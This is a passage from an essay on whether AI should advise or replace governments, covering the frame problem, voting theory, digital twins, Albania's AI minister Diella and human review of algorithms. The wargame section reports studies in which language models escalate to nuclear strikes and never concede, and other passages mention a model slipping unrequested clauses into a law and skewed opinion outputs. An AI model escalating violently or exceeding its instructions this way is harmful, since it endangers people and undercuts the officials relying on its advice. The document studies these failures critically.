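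Innerarity accepts that a government could hand its political decisions to AI, but he denies that the AI would decide better. He therefore argues that the takeover could only be an "inappropriate substitution" that led to bad decisions on central issues. The term "epistemic impossibility" sounds stronger than this claim. Many critics object that machines should not govern, whereas Innerarity's objection is that they can't govern well, so evidence about what AI systems can do may count against it.

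He also thinks people need democracy partly because they don't know what to do. Governments make mistakes, and opposition parties and free criticism make it more likely that somebody will notice them.

### The frame problem

Step 3 relies partly on the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a computer to make plans by logical deduction from a written description of the world. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in order to make a telephone call. The program could deduce that the person then knew the number, but not that the person still had a telephone, because the description didn't include the fact that looking up a number doesn't affect whether someone has a telephone. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement of that fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program might need up to 100,000 such statements.

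Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts stay the same unless an action changes them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a broader difficulty with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, told to ignore irrelevant effects, sits outside the room listing thousands of effects to ignore. To succeed, a robot has to notice the few facts that matter without checking all the rest.

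Innerarity sees this as a serious limit in politics, where people have to deal with situations nobody foresaw. Before 2020, for example, few people would have expected a virus to affect A-level grades.

### How well the description fits current AI

Innerarity writes that algorithms follow a 0/1 logic and give binary answers even when they work with probabilities. This description fits Robodebt, where people either proved their income or got a debt. But a statistical model gives a risk score, and the office that acts on it makes the yes-or-no decision, just as a human judge has to either release a defendant or not. Storing data as 0s and 1s doesn't make a computer's answers binary either, since computers store ambiguous poems the same way.

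Innerarity also writes that algorithms leave out context. Income averaging and Ofqual's grading model did, but a language model can read the whole file and change its answer because of a note that the employer had stopped paying wages. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, he still maintains that machines lack common sense and need everything explained explicitly. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games without instructions.

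His example in the interview is the Dutch benefits scandal. He says an algorithm mistook the errors of migrants with poor Dutch for fraud, and a human would have recognized them as errors at once. But staff checked the claims the algorithm scored highest by hand, and the benefits office still demanded ruinous repayments.

Language models have no theory of what is relevant, so in that sense they have not solved the frame problem. They learn from a vast amount of text which facts tend to bear on which questions, and this probably works best for situations that resemble ones people have written about. Epoch AI's tests suggest that they still have difficulty judging what is relevant, but an office can measure how often they get it wrong, and the error rate may fall with the next model.

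Step 3 is also doubtful. If a council asks a language model about young people leaving the area, the model can offer several accounts of the problem, including that there isn't one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The questions on arms control allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few of these questions and reran them, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. In the main test, which lacked that option, they nearly always picked one of the listed answers. So models can reject a badly framed question when given that option, but these results don't show that they would do so unprompted.

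The claim that a decision remains when all the evidence is in doesn't depend on how AI works. Suppose a perfect forecast shows that a bypass would save 20,000 drivers four minutes each working day and force 30 families out of their homes. The councillors may accept both figures and still disagree about whether to build it. More data can't settle the disagreement, because they already have all the relevant facts.

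An AI would not necessarily choose worse than the council. If the evidence favours neither answer, the councillors have no better evidence than the machine does. The families could object that nobody elected the AI, but that objection is about authority rather than knowledge. Innerarity himself says that democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from popular authorisation, not the quality of its decisions. He presents his limit as "less normative than epistemological", yet the normative part seems to hold up best as technology improves.

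His view of democracy as a way to catch mistakes is more convincing than his description of algorithms. If every council followed the same model, they would all tend to make the same mistakes at once. An opposition has a motive to look for those mistakes, which is a reason to keep one, though the opposition could use a model too.

### Rule by knowledge

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from human ignorance and argue that people who know more should have more power, a view usually called epistocracy, or rule by knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a version in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith, and that societies should presumptively replace an incompetent method of deciding with a competent one.

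Brennan was mainly concerned with ignorant voters, but his principle extends easily to machines. If an AI system demonstrably made better decisions than ministers, a minister who ignored it would wrong the people harmed by the resulting mistakes. In the moderate form of this argument, the system must be fair as well as accurate, and ministers must consult it but need not obey it.

Expensive mistakes give some support to the argument for automating decisions. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools after research found that the most successful schools were often small. Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling pointed out in 2006 that the least successful schools were often small too. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so chance is more likely to make it very high or very low. Software that compared the most and least successful schools would have caught the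 mistake.

Politicians may also know what works but do something else because it helps their party. An AI doesn't have to win elections, although the company that trains it may have its own interests. The argument for automating decisions because AI knows more is also stronger than it was in 2016, since AI now forecasts public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Innerarity told UOC that the world's problems are to a great extent problems of ignorance, but he takes this as a reason to value democratic debate.

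Competence can only be judged against a standard. People who agree that they want better schools can ask which method produces them, and knowledge should carry great weight in the answer. But councillors who disagree about a bypass because they have different goals share no standard for deciding whether a machine's judgment is better than theirs.

The bypass plainly harmed the 30 families who lost their homes, even though nobody can prove that building it was the wrong choice. Defenders of AI advice can argue that if nobody can tell whether a system chose the best option, nobody can tell whether it did harm, but that argument fails in this case.

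### Choosing means and choosing ends

Some political scientists take a middle position, that AI can help choose the means of a policy but the ends should be left to democratic politics. They would use an algorithm only where the goal is fairly clear and stable and similar decisions come up often enough for a system to learn from them.

Automating a decision requires an agreed goal and past cases with known answers. Tax fraud detection meets both conditions, because everyone in government wants to catch fraud and inspectors have marked thousands of past returns as honest or false. Abortion law fails the first, because people disagree about what the law should do. No archive holds past abortion laws marked right or wrong, and people who disagree about abortion would not accept one. A banking crisis falls in between. Most people want to protect jobs and savings, but there have been few crises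 and each differs from the last.

This division fits the evidence better than a ban on AI in politics or a general duty to follow what AI recommends. It would let a parliament decide that more people should finish school, and let officials use a model to help find out which kind of support achieves this.

Ends and means are hard to separate. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials usually find out how much they value one thing compared with another by choosing between actual policies, rather than by ranking their values first. A councillor may not know how much driving time a new road must save to justify losing a home until she sees the route on a map.

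The method used to reach an agreed goal can also cause harm. Software that directs police patrols may reduce burglary, which nearly everyone wants, but also lead officers to stop more innocent people. Whether fewer burglaries justify those stops is a question about goals, and it arises only because of the method used.

A calculation can also include a choice about goals that is easy to miss. The bypass would save about 333,000 hours of driving in a year of 250 working days. If the planning software values an hour at £10, the benefit is about £3.3 million a year, and at £5 it is half that. The lower value could change the recommendation from building the bypass to not building it. Somebody chose that value, but councillors who see only the recommendation may not realise that there was a choice.

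*Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (2025) warns that AI can give politicians a false sense of certainty and that its proposals can seem to have no alternative. A council could reduce both dangers by asking for several plans instead of one. The software might show the best route if an hour is worth £5 and the best if it is worth £10, and list who gains and who loses from each. The councillors would still depend on its figures, but they would have to choose for themselves and could explain their choice to the families.

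### Language models in simulated crises

International crises are a hard test for AI advice because the facts are unclear, there are few precedents, and people disagree about what to risk and for what purpose. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still shape the advice those humans get, so researchers have run simulations to see how the models behave.

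*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The researchers told the models that their actions had real consequences. On each turn, a model could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

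All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

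In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

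In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

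In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of its eight matches. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. But a ministry that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have greatly overestimated its caution under a deadline.

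The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding meant losing ground unless the opponent conceded too. The rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even while losing. No people played the game, so the study can't show that human leaders would have been more careful. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly.

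The results of the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues are less alarming. In each of its 76 crisis scenarios, models make a single recommendation rather than play a whole game. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended threatening to use them more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Part of the contrast with the games arises because each game involves many choices. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games would include at least one, which is half of the 95% that Payne found. The rest may come from the rules, the opponents, the different models or the way a crisis builds up over many turns.

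Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of their answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different military doctrines. The researchers also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is harder to defend.

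The models respond to deadlines, countries and languages, so they seem unlike the rigid, context-blind calculation that Innerarity describes, though they may respond to the wrong things. The simulations barely address his deeper point, because Payne's rules defined winning and Jensen and colleagues supplied the options. The models therefore rarely had to work out what the problem was or what their country should want.

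The causes of the escalation are also unclear. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned from a literature on international relations that focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down, but they did not test this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame with AI players and say that nobody knows what causes the escalation.

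Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now such games are useful mainly for exposing how the models fail. That seems right for wargames, but a minister may still want a model's advice in a real crisis, and an aide who asks the model only once could get a recommendation that it would not give again. The aide should at least ask several times, vary the details that shouldn't matter, and show the minister all the answers.

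## AI in the place of citizens and ministers

A government that lets its citizens choose its goals still has to find out what they want. Some researchers propose using software to predict how each citizen would vote on a question and then add up the predicted votes. Other schemes give an AI system a place in the cabinet, as Albania and the United Arab Emirates have both announced.

### Predicting every vote

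In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving every citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on bills for them. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, start from two weaknesses of current democracies. Representatives often fail to represent what their constituents want, and consulting the public directly can be costly. A member of parliament may vote on hundreds of bills between elections, and most of her constituents will never tell her what they think about any of them. Predictions of constituents' preferences could cover every bill and include people who have no time to write letters or attend public meetings.

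A prediction used to advise a legislator only has to improve on her other sources, such as letters from her angriest constituents. If the total of the predictions decided the vote, they would have to be right, and somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

Hidalgo and two colleagues tested a small version in 2024, using policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They fitted language models to some of the participants' choices between policies and used them to predict the rest. The models' predictions were more accurate than a simple rule that assumed people back everything their preferred candidate proposes. Adding the predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

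### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose the predictions are perfect. A town can afford a clinic, a library or a swimming pool, and its three voters rank them like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Clinic |
| Cem | Pool | Clinic | Library |

Ana and Cem prefer the clinic to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cem prefer the pool to the clinic. Whichever the town builds, two of its three voters would have preferred another option.

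The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. A council could break this one by voting on two options first and then putting the winner against the third. If it starts with the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to the pool. If it starts with the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which building the council chooses.

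In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule fully escapes the difficulty. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without circles, and asked for three more things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
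- No one person's ranking settles the result whatever everyone else wants.

No rule can meet all of these conditions. The Borda count, for example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, which always produces a ranking (sometimes with ties). Suppose three voters rank the clinic first, the library second and the pool last, while two others rank the library first, the pool second and the clinic last. The library wins with seven points to the clinic's six, and the pool gets two. If the council removes the pool from the list, the clinic beats the library by three votes to two.

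So the Borda count breaks the second condition, and whoever draws up the list of options can change the winner. AI developers already use something like this voting rule, perhaps without meaning to, when they pool the preferences of thousands of people through Direct Preference Optimization. This common method trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its ideal result is the model with the highest expected Borda score, according to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences.

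Arrow's theorem is easy to overstate. Circles can't occur when the options lie along a line, such as small, medium and large training budgets, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. Circles may also be fairly rare. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a circle.

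The theorem also covers only rankings. A government could instead ask people, or predict, how strongly they feel on a scale from 0 to 10, and add up the scores. It would then have to decide whether Ana's 8 means the same as Ben's 8. A model could predict both numbers exactly without settling that question. As with the conflicting fairness criteria for risk scores, more accurate data don't determine which rule to choose.

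Somebody also has to decide which preferences count at all. *Aggregation* separates out "nosy" preferences, which are about how other people live. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists anti-social preferences and the problem of combining preferences among the difficulties of aligning AI with what people prefer. If 60% of a town wants to ban a religious minority's festival, a perfect predictor will report that 60% want the ban, but many constitutions prevent such a majority from imposing it.

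### How well models reproduce opinion

Language models are still far from predicting votes perfectly. Political scientists began testing them as stand-ins for survey respondents around 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and had it predict their votes. It put the Republican candidate's share at 39% in 2012, when the survey found 40%, and at 47% in 2020, when the survey found 41%. The model was off by six points in 2020 even though the descriptions included each person's party, and an error of that size is enough to reverse many elections.

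Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and found that language models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training with human feedback, which makes a model more helpful, could make this worse. One model trained this way gave President Biden an approval rating of over 99%. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT could match the public's average feelings towards social groups, but its simulated people's answers varied too little. The same instructions also produced different results three months later.

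Those models are obsolete. Later researchers gave models far more information about each person to build what they call digital twins. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model matched about 69% of each person's answers to a standard social survey. That is better than it sounds, because the people themselves gave the same answer only about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

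A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere built twins of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2. Squaring that figure shows that the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

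The two results are compatible. When most people give the same answer, a model can match a large share of answers by always choosing it. An employment office can likewise be right about most jobseekers by predicting that nobody will stay unemployed for long. Correlation measures how well the model predicts differences between people. The new studies also asked questions less closely related to the data the twins' makers had recorded. More surprisingly, the detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of the population's average answer, which matters most for adding up votes.

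Even if AI predicted individual votes with high accuracy, the total could still be wrong. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent given 13 of a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones correctly, while an agent given the person's own written instructions predicted 71%. These were choices in an experiment, not votes, but the 74% figure can serve as an illustration. Suppose 5,200 of a town's 10,000 citizens favour a new tram line.

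| Share of supporters predicted correctly | Share of opponents predicted correctly | Overall accuracy | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74% | 74% | 51% |
| 68% | 80% | 74% | 45% |

Both models correctly predict the views of 74% of the citizens, but acting on the second model's predictions would mean cancelling a tram line that most of them want, because it misclassifies supporters more often than opponents. Errors were also uneven among the digital twins, which were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. A count of twins could therefore misrepresent poor citizens more than rich ones.

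Governments can also poll citizens cheaply instead of predicting their views. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a percentage to within about three points, 95% of the time, if the people chosen answer. Prediction makes more sense where polling is impractical, for instance when a council has hundreds of small questions to decide. *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models can reveal preferences about welfare and policy that are hard to measure with ordinary surveys. But a model's answer is harder to check when the preference is hard to measure in any other way.

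### Opinions that people have yet to form

Many people have no settled view on questions such as how to regulate water companies until somebody asks them to think about them. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to read briefing papers, question experts and discuss five major issues in small groups. Compared with a group that stayed at home, the voters changed their minds a good deal, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. An accurate prediction of their opinions before the discussions would have been a poor guide to what they thought afterwards.

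*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies such changes as another problem for systems that aim to satisfy preferences. A model might learn to forecast what people would think after a discussion, but few discussions have left records to learn from, and the forecast would depend on which arguments the designers assumed people would hear. A forecast would also deny opponents of the tram line the chance to persuade the others and to hear why they disagree, which a real debate gives them even if they lose.

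This objection applies less to replacing an opinion poll, because most people don't deliberate before they answer a pollster. Some voters don't deliberate before an election either. The objection is strongest against skipping the places where discussion happens, such as parliaments and citizens' assemblies.

AI can also help people deliberate. In a 2024 experiment, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to draft statements that a divided group might accept, based on each participant's written opinion. The participants criticised the drafts and the system revised them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants still had to form their own opinions and decide whether to endorse the statement.

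### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella, Albanian for "sun", as a minister. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption.

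Diella began in January 2025 as a text assistant on the state's online portal, answering questions and guiding people through forms, according to Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper. A few months later it gained a voice and the appearance of a woman in traditional dress. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister.

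Diella's new title changed less than Rama's promise suggested. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. DW also reported that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision since the appointment. A legal expert added that the constitution provides for human ministers. Jakes describes in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* how the avatar appeared at international conferences over the following year and became the face of Rama's anti-corruption campaign.

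In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into AKSHI. They suspect senior officials of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the officials allegedly took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The director and deputy director faced charges, as did two owners of technology companies, but by August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of them. A court ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

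The case was still open in October, and the former director had to report to the authorities twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Stories that Diella had been "arrested" are false. The Tirana Times found that false reports about the avatar had spread weeks before prosecutors announced the real investigation, and that some drew on a post by a Russian state television host.

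By late 2026 the government was describing a smaller role for Diella than it had announced. Rama said Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would gather a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. It would also oversee the technical requirements, maximum budgets and evaluation of bids, but the government said people would still make the decisions. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

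Parts of this plan are sensible. A company that no longer has to collect certificates can bid more cheaply, and software can check every tender for suspicious patterns, while inspectors have time for only a few. Rama also said that the share of tenders without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If that is right, Albania made the improvement with ordinary reforms, because the system that would use Diella did not yet exist.

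The alleged crimes also show that an incorruptible evaluator might miss corruption that takes place outside the bid file. According to the Tirana Times, prosecutors say suspects used violence and threats to make rival companies withdraw their complaints, so that companies chosen in advance would win. Even incorruptible software could then award the contract to the chosen company, because the file would contain a valid bid and no outstanding complaint.

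### The Emirati cabinet adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* adds that the system advises the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

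In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. They analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, look at what other countries do, make recommendations and check whether ministries have carried out decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). This is recommendation on the four-level scale of delegation, because ministers still have to approve a policy before it takes effect. The stated aim is faster and more accurate decisions, but a launch announcement can't show whether decisions have improved.

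A second Emirati project would use AI to help write laws. The government's site, UAE Legislation, says the system should shorten the process from months to weeks. Under a government white paper described by Out-Law News, the software would find gaps and conflicts between laws, draft new ones for review within limits that people set, and monitor each law's effects against chosen measures. The system is still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the government hopes to offer it to officials, legislators and lawyers in 2027, with specialists reviewing its drafts, and aims to cut the time the process takes by up to 70%.

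At that rate, a law that now takes 100 days would take 30. Hardly anyone would object if all the time saved came from searching old laws for conflicts, but if some of it came from the time that judges, companies or citizens have to find mistakes, the government might pass bad laws faster. The risk is greater in the Emirates than in most democracies, because the federal assembly mainly advises and there is no organised opposition with a motive to look for errors.

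In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text from a short instruction. ChatGPT had reportedly added provisions that weren't in the instruction, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. The law may well have been a good one, but the councillor's 35 colleagues had considered it without knowing that ChatGPT wrote it, which made their review less useful.

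The Emirates has since put some limits into law. Under a decree-law described by Al Amir in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, federal bodies may use AI for analysis and recommendations, but not to exercise the discretion the law gives officials. They must also tell people when AI had a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them. However, a minister who accepts every recommendation from the 32 assistants would still comply with the ban on machine discretion.

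### Who gains influence

Rama was right that an AI system can't spend a bribe, but people can influence a tender without bribing the evaluator if they can affect how it calculates. Suppose two companies bid to build a road. One asks €10 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, and the other asks €12 million and scores 90. The software gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the other 83, in proportion.

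| Weight on price / quality | Total for the €10 million bid | Total for the €12 million bid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| 50% / 50% | 85.0 | 86.7 |

Both sets of weights look reasonable, but they give the contract to different companies. An official who knows roughly what the bids will be can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, even though the software applies them without favouritism. In Albania, the agency that built the AI minister, Diella, reports to the prime minister, and its former leaders are under investigation for rigging tenders. This doesn't show that anyone has tampered with Diella, but it does show why the honesty of the people who control the software matters more than whether the software applies the weights impartially.

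Whoever runs a simulation of citizens influences the result by choosing which options to list, which voting rule to apply and what to tell the model about each person. The company that supplies the model influences it too, usually without intending to. The training that produced a 99% approval rating for President Biden was meant to make the model more helpful. ChatGPT's simulated opinions changed within three months even though the researchers used the same instructions.

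The Emirati cabinet also depends on someone's choices about which countries the 32 assistants treat as examples of best practice and which measures count as success for a new law. Gulf News, which published both of Al Amir's reports, also says the country has enlisted 17 AI partners to help transform half of government operations, and that Abu Dhabi is working with OpenAI to speed up public services.

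Civil servants have always influenced ministers by choosing which options to show them, and consultants sell governments advice that nobody outside can check. Software is in some ways easier to supervise, because an agency can keep a copy of every instruction, weight and version, and run the same tender again with different settings. The Albanian government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable. Audits would help only if the auditors could see the settings as well as the results, and did not work for AKSHI or for anyone who stands to win a contract.

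## Human review, appeal and responsibility

Governments that automate decisions usually promise that a person will check the results. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for such a check. The mildest forbid only decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials be free to override the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. He argues that most research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably, so the rules give agencies "a false sense of security" about tools they perhaps shouldn't use at all. Field trials have had more mixed results.

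### How a check can fail

A reviewer can accept an output that is wrong or overrule one that is right. Most concern is about the first mistake, which psychologists call automation bias when it comes from trusting a machine too much. But wrongly overruling the system can do as much harm, especially when the system is accurate. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its mistakes but also overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If the software made 40 mistakes, the reviewer would correct 24 of them but introduce 48 new ones.

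| Mistakes by the software alone | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 50 | 30 | about 48 | about 68 |

The same reviewer removes 80 mistakes from the weaker system's results and adds about 18 to the better one's. If e is the software's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

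e × c > (1 − e) × w

If 5% of automated decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 5% of the correct ones has to catch more than 95% of the mistakes to reduce the total number of errors. That is hard when 19 of every 20 files need no change. This calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, but an agency may reasonably accept a few undeserved payments to avoid one wrongful refusal.

To catch the software's mistakes without adding many of their own, reviewers need time to read the file and access to information the software didn't have. Reviewers who see only the software's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. Reviewers also need authority to change the result. A rule can easily grant this authority, but reviewers may hesitate to use it if managers make them explain every override and never an agreement.

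### Judges with risk scores

It is hard to tell whether risk scores reduced pretrial detention in New Jersey. Judges there began to use them widely in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then. But the same reform nearly abolished cash bail, and they point out that such falls are hard to separate from a wider movement for reform among prosecutors. Detention might have fallen about as much if New Jersey had made the same change to bail without giving judges any scores.

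A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this problem. At a defendant's first hearing there, the judge either sets cash bail or allows a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the points score described earlier.

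| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 76% of the time after seeing it and about 70% of the time without seeing it. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a tool's influence.

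Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's mistakes in the two groups, even though missing outcomes, as in the New York study, make it impossible to count them all. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without recommendations, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and 600 of those defendants behave well. With recommendations, the judge grants 760, and 610 behave well, so 150 people on signature bonds misbehave in each group. An unknown number N in each group would behave well on a signature bond, and random assignment makes N about the same in both. The judge therefore imposes needless cash bail on N − 600 people without recommendations and N − 610 with them. N cancels when the two are subtracted, so the recommendations prevent about ten mistakes.

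In the real trial, the recommendations made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate, which was already lower than the tool's. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men rated as risky. If so, the score could have changed decisions in ways that matter to the people affected without changing the average.

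Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges elsewhere also often override risk scores, for both good and bad reasons. In Virginia, a tool recommends which low-risk offenders could avoid prison. Judges who departed from its advice were more lenient to some offenders depending on age, marriage and employment, but gave Black offenders longer sentences. A study of 62 bail judges found that some did better than the algorithm they overrode. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address predicted little.

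Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on these tools too much, and the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. This counts against part of Green's argument. But judges are unusually independent, and a junior official with a daily quota may behave differently.

### Caseworkers and doctors with AI advice

Caseworkers can ignore a tool's suggestions. In a Swiss pilot that Stefanie Behncke and colleagues reported in 2009, half the caseworkers in the participating employment offices, chosen at random, could see which programme a model expected to help each jobseeker most. They remained free to choose and largely ignored the suggestions, so the pilot couldn't show whether following the model would have helped jobseekers.

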